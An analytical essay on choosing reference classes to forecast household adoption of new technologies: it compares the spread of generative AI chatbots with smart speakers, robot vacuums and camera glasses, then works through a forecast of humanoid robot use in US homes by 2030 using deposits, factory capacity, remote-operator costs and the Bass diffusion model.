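A forecaster can usually estimate how fast a new product will spread from how fast similar products spread, but the estimate depends heavily on which products count as similar. About two years after launch, 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI, software that produces text and images on request. At the same point, smart speakers had reached 7% of people aged 12 and over, and iRobot had sold a million Roombas, enough for less than 1% of American households. A forecaster could therefore defend almost any two-year adoption rate from near zero to nearly half for a new household AI product.

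Smart speakers, home robots and connected ovens all spread less than their demonstrations suggested. Chatbots are the strongest case against assuming that every demonstration overpredicts adoption by as much. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free service that anyone could try on their own questions, so the public didn't have to guess how it would work outside conditions the company had chosen.

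### How many people use chatbots

The 45% figure, for late 2024, comes from *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026) by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who have tracked generative AI use in the United States since August 2024. Every quarter, they survey about 5,000 people aged 18 to 64 online. The survey company Qualtrics recruits participants from a paid panel, which is not a random sample. The researchers therefore set quotas for age, education, income and other traits, then weight the answers to match the government's monthly labor force survey.

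*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses an online panel, which could easily overstate the use of an online product. The paper reports, however, that the panel's figure for ChatGPT closely matches one from a survey that drew addresses at random and included people without internet access. The panel also matches official figures on earnings and working from home, which the researchers had not used to select participants.

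The early figures, however, have been revised upward by five points, about as much as half a year of growth. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) gave 39.4% for the first survey, in August 2024, while the researchers' current series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, has 44.6% for the same quarter.

| Quarter | Use generative AI at all | Used it outside work in the past week |
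|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 44.6% | 28.7% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 51.9% | 38.3% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 55.9% | 42.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 61.8% | 47.9% |

The right-hand column, from the series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Use Last Week Outside of Work*, is the better guide to household use. In the second quarter of 2026, 54.8% used generative AI outside work at all, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*, so 87% of those users had done so in the past week. Among Alexa owners, the weekly rate was 56% to 74%. The comparison favors chatbots, because someone who has given up on ChatGPT will probably say they don't use it, while someone who has given up on an Echo still counts as an owner.

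Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a monitor that collects several surveys, puts adoption at 62% in May 2026. That figure almost certainly comes from Bick and colleagues, so it isn't independent evidence for their estimate. The monitor also reports that nearly 90% of users use the tools every week but only a quarter use them every day, which works out to about 15% of working-age adults.

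Estimates of daily use vary widely. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey from February, found that 49% of all adults used chatbots and 24% used them at least about once a day (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). In March, 8% of adults told the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos that they used AI on at least six days a week. That share had risen to 19% by August, according to *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman). In November, an industry association reported 30% daily use in *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026).

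Part of the spread in estimates of daily use is real growth, but part comes from how surveys word the question. People who use a chatbot on most working days may well tick "about once a day", but they don't use it six days a week. Estimates of weekly use are closer together. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) found that 50% had used an AI service in the past week, close to Bick and colleagues' figure for use outside work.

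Growth may slow before chatbots reach everyone. Two thirds of the non-users in Gottfried and colleagues' survey thought they were unlikely to start within a year, and a fifth thought they were at least somewhat likely to. If that fifth started, use would rise from 49% to about 59% of adults. Among people over 65, about three quarters never use a chatbot. But stated intentions are weak evidence, and older people also came late to earlier technologies. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) found that 34% of registered voters over 65 had used AI in the past week, about the share of over-65s who were online in 2007.

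### Two years instead of eight

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* compares ChatGPT with twentieth-century household technologies such as electricity, the telephone and the microwave oven. Products have tended to spread faster over time. The trend line for the time taken to reach 70% of American households fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 years in 2000. Epoch AI extended trend lines like this one to 2022 and compared them with estimates of ChatGPT's weekly use.

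| Share of the United States | Time implied by past household technologies | ChatGPT, weekly use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 8 years | Just under 2 years |
| 30% | About 10.5 years | About 2.5 years |
| 50% | About 12 years | |
| 70% | About 13 years | |

The historical figures are for households that had a technology, while the ChatGPT figures are for individuals who used it in a given week. This difference makes ChatGPT's adoption look lower by comparison. If 10% of people used it and they were scattered at random among households of two or three, about 23% of households would have had a user. If users lived together, the household share would be closer to 10%. Weekly use is also a stricter test than having a product in the house.

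Epoch AI had to estimate the American figures because OpenAI reports only its worldwide users. It multiplied OpenAI's weekly total by the American share of visits to the ChatGPT website, which leaves out the phone app. A survey estimate supports the first row. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) cites a finding by Bick and colleagues that, in the second half of 2024, 18% of working-age adults had used ChatGPT outside work in the past week. Working-age adults are about 60% of the population, so that is about 11% of all Americans before counting teenagers or retired people. The jump from 10% to 30% in six months is harder to believe, since weekly use outside work rose by only about six points in Bick and colleagues' survey over roughly the same period.

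Survivorship bias is a bigger problem for anyone reusing the eight-year figure. To fit its lines, Epoch AI kept only technologies that had reached 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of households. This excludes everything that stalled or failed, as well as the internet, which had not reached 70% when the data ended in 2005. Epoch AI found that this choice made little difference to its conclusions about ChatGPT, but eight years is the typical time to 10% for products that eventually reached most homes. A forecaster doesn't know whether a new robot will be one of them, and the most common outcome for a product picked at random may be never to reach 10%.

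The starting date is also open to argument. OpenAI had offered an earlier language model, GPT-3, to developers since 2020. Counting from then would add about two years, and ChatGPT would still have taken half the time that the trend implies. Bick and colleagues date each technology from its first mass-market product, which for the personal computer was the IBM PC of August 1981 and for the internet was its opening to commercial traffic in April 1995. By that method, generative AI reached nearly 40% of working-age adults within two years. The internet took about five years to reach a similar level, and the personal computer took about twelve.

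Fast early adoption doesn't guarantee high adoption later. Smart speakers also spread faster than Epoch AI's trend at first, passing 10% of people in about three years, but they took nearly twelve years to reach half of homes with internet access, about what the trend implies. Chatbots have stayed ahead of the trend for longer, with half of Americans using AI weekly less than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

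### Why a chatbot spreads faster than an oven

One reason for the difference is that chatbots run on devices people already own. CTA's *2026 U.S. Consumer Technology Ownership & Market Potential* (2026), a survey by the consumer electronics trade association, found smartphones in 97% of American households. Bick and colleagues said generative AI's lead over the personal computer at home was "likely because of differences in portability and cost" (quoted in VentureBeat, *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds*). Anthropic (2025), which sells a chatbot and so has an interest in the question, attributes AI's rapid adoption to its usefulness, existing digital infrastructure and ease of use, since people can type or speak to it without training.

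A more systematic way to compare products is to use the five attributes that Everett Rogers said people weigh when deciding whether to adopt something: relative advantage, compatibility (with their habits), complexity, trialability and observability (how easily others can see the results). Rogers estimated that these attributes explain about half to almost nine tenths of the variation in how fast innovations spread.

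The scores in this table are rough judgements. A score of five means that the attribute strongly favours fast adoption, so a simple product gets a high score for complexity. The oven is an ordinary oven with connected features, and the robot is a humanoid such as 1X's NEO.

| Attribute | Chatbot | Smart speaker | Connected oven | Home robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
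| Compatibility | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Complexity | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Trialability | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Observability | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 19 + 2 = 21 | 16 | 7 | 12 |

On relative advantage, 61% of chatbot users told Gottfried and colleagues that chatbots made them at least a little more productive. A speaker plays music hands-free, which is pleasant but not very different from using a phone. The oven bakes equally well offline. A robot that did all the housework would deserve a five, but one that works slowly and sometimes needs a remote operator does not.

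The chatbot's greatest strength is its compatibility with existing habits. People were already used to typing questions into a text box, and 86% of chatbot users use one to search for information. Blank and colleagues tested this idea with browsing records from the home computers of over 200,000 American households. They measured how much time each household spent in 2021 on websites whose functions ChatGPT could largely take over, such as reference and homework sites. Households one standard deviation higher in this browsing were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have tried ChatGPT by the end of 2024, when only 16.3% of all households had tried it on a home computer. The records leave out phones, so the share that had tried it on any device was higher.

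Lack of skill seems to keep few people from using chatbots. Only 29% of non-users gave not knowing how to use one as a major reason, compared with 60% who were not interested and 54% who worried about their personal information. Trying a chatbot takes a few minutes, whereas trying the NEO robot costs $499 for a month's subscription, and people don't install an oven just to try its app. The robot's only advantage is observability. Visitors will notice it, but they won't know someone uses a chatbot unless that person talks about it.

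Ranking the products by total score matches actual adoption, except that it puts the robot ahead of the oven. This error comes from simply adding the scores. A robot that almost nobody can afford will not spread just because everyone notices it, so a forecaster should treat a score of one as a likely bottleneck, whatever the total. People who score products after the fact will also tend to give successful ones high scores. A careful forecaster in November 2022 might have given ChatGPT two for relative advantage, because it often invented facts. But its scores for compatibility, complexity and trialability would have been much the same as now, which would have been enough to put it well ahead of the speaker.

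Rogers's list omits two things that helped chatbots spread. The first is supply. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within about two months, while iRobot took over two decades to sell 40 million Roombas. Even a robot that everyone wanted could spread only as fast as factories could build it. The second is that people can learn to use a chatbot in one setting and then use it in another. Bick and colleagues found that people whose circumstances made them more likely to use generative AI at work were also more likely to use it at home. They suggest that people have to learn the tool only once. People have no comparable way to get used to a connected oven at work before using one at home.

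### Filling time, saving time and price

In *Household Appliances and the Use of Time*, Bowden and Offer (1994) compared the United States and Britain since the 1920s and found that appliances that can save time on housework, such as washing machines, spread more slowly than appliances that fill time with entertainment, such as radios and televisions. They argue that housework appliances did not shorten the time people spent on housework until television gave them something else to do. Entertainment got better and cheaper quickly, met a strong need for stimulation, and appealed to both men and women, whereas housework appliances were mainly for women. Families therefore put entertainment first when they had money for appliances.

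This helps explain why so many smart speaker owners use them mainly for music, and why a robot vacuum might struggle to compete with a new television. It is also a reason for caution about home robots, whose makers mostly promise to save time. The makers might do better to offer company or entertainment as well, but earlier social robots lost much of their appeal when the novelty wore off.

Chatbots don't fit the pattern neatly. About half of chatbot users use them for fun, but far more use them to look things up. Blank and colleagues found that households used ChatGPT mostly during productive tasks such as schoolwork, job searches and research. After adopting it, households spent about as long as before on productive browsing and more on leisure. The researchers estimate that ChatGPT roughly doubled the efficiency of productive online tasks, though that figure depends on their model of how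 people allocate time. If they are right, chatbots are a time-saving product that spread as fast as entertainment. This may be because a free product doesn't compete with a television for the family budget.

Price matters most for products that households have to buy. In *Will It Ever Fly?*, Golder and Tellis (1997) studied 31 categories of new household durables that eventually succeeded, to find when sales "took off", or changed from slow to rapid growth. In categories introduced after the Second World War, sales took off about six years after launch on average. By then the price had typically dropped to 63% of its original level, and fewer than 2% of the eventual buyers had bought one.

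The Echo fits this account reasonably well. Amazon launched it at $199 in 2014, and by 2017, when sales were accelerating, an Echo Dot cost about $50. For NEO, a drop to 63% of the launch price would mean about $12,600, still more than most families spend on all their appliances together, so the average is a poor target for a product with such a high starting price. Chatbots didn't have to wait for prices to fall because their basic version was free from the first day. Golder and Tellis's sample also leaves out products that never took off, so its six-year figure, like Epoch AI's eight-year one, describes only successful products.

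### Robot vacuums and camera glasses

Robot vacuums show that a low price is not enough for widespread adoption. They have cost a few hundred dollars since 2002 and work well enough for millions of people. Yet Interpret's *Robot vacuum cleaners are still mostly for the early adopter tech crowd* found around 2021 that 14% of American consumers owned one. YouGov's *How Americans use and replace their vacuum cleaners* found 15% in a later survey of 1,070 adults, and the Pew survey of February 2026 found 13%. The three surveys used different questions, so the small differences between them are not meaningful, but ownership has clearly remained low.

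Interpret also found that 13% of consumers intended to buy a robot vacuum in the coming months. If just half of them had bought their first robot vacuum, ownership would have passed 20%. So intentions to buy overpredicted adoption even for a product that shoppers could see in any large electronics store.

Manufacturers shipped 32.7 million cleaning robots worldwide in 2025, 20% more than the year before, according to IDC's *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026). The total includes robots for lawns, windows and pools, which grew fastest, and many of the vacuums must have replaced older ones or been sold outside the United States. A forecaster who saw only this total would expect American ownership to be rising.

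Camera glasses have started faster. Google sold an early version, Google Glass, for $1,500 from 2013 and withdrew it from general sale in January 2015 after complaints about privacy and appearance. In October 2023 Meta and the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica introduced Ray-Ban glasses with a camera and a voice assistant, starting at $299. They cost a fifth as much as Glass and were more compatible with what people already wore because they looked like ordinary glasses. EssilorLuxottica reported selling about two million pairs by the end of 2024 and more than seven million in 2025. Even if each of those nine million or so pairs had gone to a different American adult, fewer than 4% of American adults would have owned one at the end of 2025.

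Sales of the Ray-Ban Meta glasses are well ahead of the Roomba's at the same age and behind the smart speaker's. Most of the sales came in the second full year, which looks like the takeoff that Golder and Tellis describe. But sales figures don't measure how many owners still use the camera or the assistant after a few months, and owners can keep wearing the glasses as sunglasses after they stop charging them.

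### Four questions for a new product

To choose a reference class, a forecaster can ask whether the product needs new hardware, installation, a change of habit, or enough trust to let a machine move around the home, handle breakable things or come near children. Each "yes" is a reason to compare it with products that households adopted more slowly.

| Product | New hardware | Installation | Change of habit | Physical trust | US share about two years after launch |
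|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | No | No | Slight | No | 45% of people aged 18 to 64 |
| Smart speaker | Yes | Slight | Some | No | 7% of people aged 12 and over |
| Camera glasses | Yes | Slight | Some | No | Under 4% of adults |
| Robot vacuum | Yes | Some | Some | Some | Under 1% of households |
| Humanoid home robot | Yes | Some | Large | A great deal | Not yet known |

The shares decline in the expected order. This is no more than an encouraging sign, because there are only four finished cases and they were chosen partly because their histories are well known. The shares are also based on counts of different things, but most of the gaps between them are too wide for this to change the order.

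The questions should be about the feature the company demonstrated, because a family may get that feature in a product it was buying anyway. Suppose ovens last 15 years and every new one has Wi-Fi. About 7% of households would then get a connected oven each year, whether or not they wanted one, and 10% would have one in a year and a half, faster than ChatGPT's weekly use grew. If a third of the owners used the connected features regularly, as in the survey of four northwestern states, regular use would take about four and a half years to reach 10%. Households that get the hardware through a replacement purchase still have to install it and change their habits.

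Once the forecaster has picked several comparable products, including some that failed, the next step is to decide how much weight each deserves. Suppose a chatbot company announces a $150 talking device for the bedside table. A forecaster might see a 50% chance that it spreads like the smart speaker, a 40% chance that it fails like Humane's AI Pin, and a 10% chance that it spreads like a chatbot, because it runs the same software. The average forecast for two years after launch is

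0.50 × 7% + 0.40 × 0% + 0.10 × 45% = 8%.

More than half of the 8% forecast comes from the 10% chance that the device spreads like a chatbot. But chatbots spread quickly largely because people didn't have to buy anything, and households would have to buy this device. If the forecaster moves that 10% to the chance of failure, the forecast drops to 3.5%.

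## A worked forecast of humanoid robots in US homes by 2030

Several companies have shown humanoid robots doing housework and some are taking orders, but very few households have lived with one. This forecast estimates how many of the roughly 130 million households in the United States will have bought or rented a humanoid robot by the end of 2030, and how many will be using one at least once a week. 1X's NEO is the best starting point because the company has published a price, an order count and a production target.

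### What 1X showed and promised

1X opened orders for NEO on 28 October 2025, presenting it as a housekeeper that would fold laundry, organize shelves and tidy rooms. *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* (Oitzman, 2025) describes a feature that lets owners give the robot a list of chores and a time to do them. If NEO doesn't know a chore, the owner can book a 1X employee to steer it remotely. The abilities 1X promised from the first day were simpler, such as opening the door to guests, fetching things and turning off the lights at night.

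When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO around its launch, the robot did none of its tasks autonomously and sometimes fell over (Merritt, 2025, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). In January 2026, 1X announced a "World Model", software trained on large amounts of video, which it said let NEO attempt tasks with objects and rooms it had never encountered (1X, 2026). But when 1X demonstrated new hands in July by having NEO pick grapes and screw in a light bulb, engineers had scripted some of the movements or were controlling them live (钟, 2026, *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, citing an interview in WIRED).

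Customers placed 10,000 orders in five days, as many robots as 1X expected to build in the first year. Six months later, 1X announced in *NEO Factory* (2026) that its plant in Hayward, California, had begun full-scale production. It said its own staff would get the first robots, to test them at home, and told customers that "some of you will get your NEO this year, some will get them later."

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no confirmed delivery of 1X's NEO to a paying household. In late October, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра announced in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) that humanoids had finally reached people's apartments, but the article's summary says only that NEO is on sale and works under an operator in a virtual reality headset. In the spring, heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers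 in 2026* gave the end of the year as the target for the first private customers. If 1X meets that target, it will probably deliver only a handful of robots, so a forecaster should count household adoption from 2027 at the earliest.

### The other makers

When 1X opened orders, Tesla and the Californian company Figure were both planning to ship household robots by the end of 2026. Tesla has since delayed its launch by at least a year. In September 2026 Musk said sales to the public could begin in late 2027 (Ensegundos.do, *Elon Musk pone fecha a Optimus*, 2026). In October he said Tesla would start delivering Optimus to other companies around the end of 2027, beginning with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial jobs. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the AI, the hands and the robot's durability all still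 needed work. On 3 December Musk told shareholders to expect a useful Optimus made at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026). If factories come first, American families are unlikely to get many Optimus robots before 2028 or 2029.

Figure has published the most informative test of housework so far. In September 2026 it took its robots to 30 rented homes around San Francisco that they had never entered, and had them tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Without prior training on Figure's large collection of recorded human behavior, the same model had a success rate of only 9%, according to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026).

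The scoring was strict. A robot had to put away all of the 13 to 15 toys in a living room to succeed, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as a failure, according to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. But Figure chose the three chores and had trained the model on each of them in other places. A robot that finishes 56% of such chores is well short of the roughly 90% that laundry would need, though it is much closer than a robot that finishes 9%.

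Other companies are further behind. Sunday, another American maker, planned to begin a trial of its home robot in late 2026, according to Sacra's *Figure's Home-Data Strategy*. Tuesday Labs, a New York company, has copied 1X's terms for its own two-legged robot, Voxel, with a $200 refundable deposit and an expected price of $20,000. It aims to deliver Voxel in 2028 or later, and the hardware still needs a major redesign, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

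Before NEO's launch, investors and founders told Sifted that it would be years before robots were safe enough for homes. 1X began selling NEO sooner than they expected, but the past year's evidence suggests they may still be right about safety.

### Published forecasts

The research firm Counterpoint expects companies to ship more than 50,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2026, 210% more than in 2025, according to 钛媒体's *机构：2026年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300%*. That forecast looks safe because companies had already shipped over 38,000 by the end of September (东方财富网, *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*, 2026). Counterpoint expects service businesses and industry to drive growth over the next five years, and does not list homes as a main source.

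Few humanoid robots currently go to homes either. Of those shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than 60% went to entertainment, education, research and data collection, 19% to guiding visitors and helping shoppers, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses (杨, 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*). That leaves less than 3%, or fewer than 700 robots, for all other uses, and household robots could be only a part of those.

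Even the total number of humanoids shipped is uncertain. For the same six months, Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 and Counterpoint more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). IDC counted nearly 25,000 and gave Chinese companies 95% of the market, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). IDC also reported that China accounted for 77.9% of shipments, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). If 77.9% is the share of robots shipped to China, only about 5,500 went to all other countries combined, for all uses.

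Shipment counts can overstate how many robots are working. Alex Zhou, who founded the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimates that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but that only a few thousand were working. Customers had bought most of the others for entertainment, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026).

These figures allow a rough forecast from the top down. Suppose shipments double every year from 50,000 in 2026. Companies would then ship 100,000, 200,000, 400,000 and 800,000 robots in the next four years, or 1.5 million in all. If a tenth went to homes, and a quarter of those homes were American, the result would be

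1,500,000 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 37,500 households.

If shipments tripled each year, as they did in 2026, they would total about 6 million over the four years, and the forecast would be about 150,000 households. Both shares are guesses, and the 10% for homes is more than three times the largest share homes could have taken in early 2026. Even so, 150,000 is only 0.12% of American households.

### From deposits to purchases

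A forecast can also start from the 10,000 orders, which brought 1X about $2 million in deposits toward $200 million worth of robots. 1X refunds the deposit on the terms that Tuesday Labs copied, so customers who lose interest can cancel without losing money. Most people on the list will be able to read the first owners' opinions before they have to pay the rest.

Suppose 80% of the orders came from the United States. If a third of those customers complete their orders, about 2,700 households would get a robot. The total would be 800 if a tenth do and 5,600 if 70% do. The rental plan should help, because it commits a household to six months at $499 a month, or $2,994, instead of $20,000, though it also makes it much easier for households to stop using the robot.

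Business customers' commitments can be slow to turn into revenue. Agility Robotics, which has sold humanoids for longer than its rivals, had commitments covering nine sites when it went public in November 2026. In the first half of that year, it sold no robots and had $174,362 in revenue. Companies that sign contracts are more firmly committed than families who put down $200, so a one-third conversion rate for household deposits may be too high.

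The speed of the first orders is also weak evidence of later demand. Taking 10,000 orders in five days would come to 730,000 a year if that pace continued, but the people who order in the first week are the ones who were waiting for such a product. 1X was still quoting the five-day figure six months later.

### What the factories can supply

1X says its two California plants can build up to 10,000 robots a year and that it will reach 100,000 a year by the end of 2027. If output climbs steadily through 2027 and then holds at 100,000 a year, 1X would build 55,000 robots in 2027 and 300,000 over the following three years, or 355,000 in all. If every one went to a different American household, 0.27% of households would have a NEO.

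Some of these robots won't go to American homes. 1X has agreed to supply up to 10,000 NEOs between 2026 and 2030 to companies owned by the investment firm EQT, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*, and it plans to sell outside the United States from 2027. If 1X's plan fully succeeds and American homes get 70% of the remaining robots, they will have about 240,000, enough for 0.19% of households.

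Motor production at the Hayward plant suggests how far actual output lagged behind capacity. The plant had made 17,000 motors by 30 April 2026. Each of NEO's hands has 22 independently moving joints, and 1X describes fitting motors to drive each of them. If each joint has one motor, the hands alone need 44, so 17,000 motors were enough for fewer than 400 robots. The plant was new and had a reason to start slowly, but a company that had built a few hundred robots by April 2026 would have to increase its output enormously to reach 100,000 a year about twenty months later. Oitzman (2026) reported in *1X begins production of NEO humanoids in California facility* that this early output was going to research and to the tests in employees' homes.

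Only Tesla's plans are large enough to change the total. It has installed most of a production line designed for a million robots a year, but Musk expects it to take at least a year to reach that rate. The robot has about 10,000 parts, and the part in shortest supply will limit output, as 易 (2026) reported in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. Tesla has not published its current output or any orders, and it intends to keep 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practice tasks. For 1% of American households to have a humanoid by the end of 2030, companies would have to deliver 1.3 million to American homes.

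### What the operators cost

Remote operators let 1X sell a robot before its software can do all the housework, but somebody has to pay them. Suppose a NEO works two hours a day, or 60 hours a month, and an operator costs $25 an hour including equipment and supervision. If operators control a share a of those hours, the monthly cost is

60 × $25 × a = $1,500a.

At a = 1, the operator costs three times the $499 rent. At a = 0.33, the operator costs as much as the rent, before 1X has paid for the robot.

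Now suppose the robot costs $15,000 to build and deliver and lasts three years. The hardware would cost $417 a month, leaving $82 to pay for a little over three hours of an operator's time. NEO would have to work without help about 95% of the time for 1X to break even, even with no other expenses. If the robot lasted five years, the hardware would cost $250 a month and 1X could afford ten hours of help, or 17% of the robot's working time. Durability therefore matters almost as much as intelligence. Musk has named durability as one of Optimus's unsolved problems, including making sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use.

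Under the same assumptions, a household that buys the robot outright pays $5,000 more than it cost to build, which covers 200 operator hours. Those hours would last almost three years if operators did a tenth of the work, and ten months if they did a third.

1X would also struggle to hire enough operators. With 100,000 robots in homes and operators controlling a tenth of the hours, it would need 600,000 operator hours a month. A full-time operator might provide 140, so the company would need about 4,300 people, twenty times as many as worked at the Hayward plant in April. Many households would want help at the same time of day, which would raise the number further.

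1X could spend less on operators by having each one supervise several robots, hiring in countries with lower wages, or rationing operators' time. It may accept losses on the first few thousand robots, because every hour an operator spends on a new chore produces training data. That data won't justify the losses at 100,000 robots. Unless NEO can do most of its work alone by then, 1X will have to raise the price, limit the help or sell fewer robots.

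### How many would keep using it

A household that stops using a rented robot can send it back. Suppose that 5% of renters cancel each month once their six-month commitment ends. Two years after they started renting, about 40% (0.95¹⁸) would still have the robot. If 2% cancelled each month, about 70% would. Nobody knows the real rate, because no household has yet reached the end of its commitment.

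The forecast uses 60% as a middle value for the share of buyers and renters still using the robot each week at the end of 2030, with 40% and 75% as the low and high values. Evidence from other products gives a similar range. Between 56% and 74% of Alexa owners used their device in a given week, and three of the nine households that tried a Roomba for six months made it part of their cleaning routine. People who have paid $20,000 for a robot have more reason to keep using it than people who got one for free, but they also expect more from it.

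### The Bass model

The calculations so far show what companies could deliver, but they don't show how many households would want a humanoid. For that, forecasters often use the formula that Frank Bass published in 1969. It assumes that people adopt a product for two reasons. Some do so unprompted, and the model calls their yearly rate p. Others follow people who already have it, at a rate q that counts for more as ownership spreads. At any moment, the chance that a household which has not yet adopted will do so is

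p + qF(t),

where F(t) is the fraction of the market ceiling already reached after t years. Solving this gives

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t)).

p has averaged about 0.03 and q about 0.38 across many past products. With those values, a product reaches 3.6% of its ceiling after one year, 8.5% after two, 15% after three, 23% after four, 33% after five and 81% after ten. The forecaster multiplies these percentages by the ceiling to get the number of households.

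Sales in the first few years provide almost no information about the ceiling. For example, one hypothetical robot might have a ceiling of 1 million households and the average values of p and q. Another might have a ceiling of 5 million, but a smaller share of households adopt it unprompted (p = 0.006) and followers respond slightly less to earlier adopters (q = 0.33).

| Years on sale | Households reached, ceiling of 1 million | Households reached, ceiling of 5 million |
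|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,000 | 35,000 |
| 2 | 85,000 | 84,000 |
| 3 | 151,000 | 151,000 |
| 5 | 331,000 | 362,000 |
| 10 | 813,000 | 1,658,000 |

No forecaster could use the first three years of sales to tell these two products apart, and after five years their sales still differ by only 9%. In year ten, though, one is approaching its ceiling and the other has two thirds of its growth ahead. Early sales depend mainly on the ceiling multiplied by p, so a large market with a small share of eager buyers looks like a small market with a large share. Forecasters can start to estimate the ceiling from sales only when growth slows.

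The model also describes only demand for humanoids, not how many factories can make. If 5% of American households would eventually adopt one, the average curve implies that 230,000 would do so in the first year, while 1X's stated capacity is 10,000. The factory's output would then limit early sales, so they wouldn't measure demand. A waiting list would be evidence of more demand only if the people on it had paid more than a refundable $200 deposit.

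So the ceiling has to be estimated from other evidence. Robot vacuums, which cost a few hundred dollars, have reached about one American adult in seven after more than twenty years. A humanoid that did most chores unsupervised might appeal to far more people, but few could afford it at current prices, so 5% is a reasonable high value. The low value comes from the deposits. If the 5,600 households in the optimistic conversion were a full year's demand, and that were 3.6% of the ceiling, the ceiling would be about 157,000 households, or 0.12% of US households, which the low case rounds to 0.1%. The middle case uses 0.5%, or one household in 200. This is a judgment about demand for a $20,000 machine that still needs help, and other forecasters could easily justify 0.3% or 1%.

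### Low, middle and high cases

In each case, the Bass curve starts when companies begin steady deliveries to paying households and uses the average values of p and q. The result is then compared with what the factories could supply.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady deliveries begin | Start of 2029 | Start of 2028 | Start of 2027 |
| Market ceiling | 0.1% of households | 0.5% | 5% |
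| Share of ceiling reached by the end of 2030 | 8.5% | 15% | 23% |
| Households that want one by then | 11,000 | 98,000 | 1.5 million |
| Robots available for US homes | Enough | 109,000 | 980,000 |
| Households that have bought or rented one | 11,000 (0.01%) | 98,000 (0.08%) | 980,000 (0.75%) |
| Share using it weekly | 40% | 60% | 75% |
| Households using it weekly | 4,400 (0.003%) | 59,000 (0.05%) | 740,000 (0.6%) |

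In the low case, the first owners are disappointed, operators stay expensive and the companies turn to factories and shops, where most of the growth already is. In the middle case, 1X reaches its target of 100,000 robots a year at the end of 2029, two years late. EQT's companies take some of its robots, and 70% of the rest are sold to American homes. Its output is then just enough to meet demand, and rivals' robots would add some spare supply. The result falls between the top-down estimates of 37,500 and 150,000.

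The high case requires 1X to meet its plan in full, all makers other than 1X and Tesla to sell as many robots combined to American homes as 1X does, and Tesla to build 2 million Optimus robots in 2029 and 2030 and sell a quarter of them to American households. Even then, production falls half a million robots short of demand.

If the three cases have chances of 40%, 50% and 10%, the average is about 150,000 households. Almost two thirds of that average comes from the high case, so the middle case is a better single forecast, at around 100,000 households, or slightly less than one in a thousand. There is perhaps a one in twenty chance that more than 1% of US households will have bought or rented a humanoid by the end of 2030.

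Those odds allow for rapid progress in AI. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated software, and a better model could improve every robot already in homes overnight. If Figure's 56% rose to 95% by 2028, the 0.5% ceiling would be far too low. But better software would still need robots to run on. Companies will ship somewhat more than 50,000 humanoids worldwide for all purposes in 2026, and the high case already puts nearly twenty times that many in American homes within four years.

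### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time in the middle case shows how much each affects the forecast. The figures count households that use a humanoid weekly at the end of 2030, without the limit on supply.

| Input changed | With the low case's value | Middle case | With the high case's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of steady deliveries | 33,000 | 59,000 | 91,000 |
| Share using it weekly | 39,000 | 59,000 | 73,000 |
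| Market ceiling | 12,000 | 59,000 | 587,000 |

The ceiling affects the result far more than any other input. Its highest value is fifty times its lowest, and it is the hardest input to estimate from early sales. The start date and weekly use each change the result by less than a factor of three. The choice of p matters nearly as much as the start date. An expensive machine may attract fewer unprompted buyers than the average product, which would lower p. Halving p to 0.015 cuts the share of the ceiling reached in three years from 15% to 8%.

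Supply changes this ranking at the high end. If the ceiling were 5% but factories still produced only 109,000 robots for American homes, weekly users would rise only from 59,000 to 65,000. A very appealing robot would therefore make little difference by 2030 without large factories, but a very unappealing one would lower the forecast regardless of supply.

### Evidence that would change the forecast

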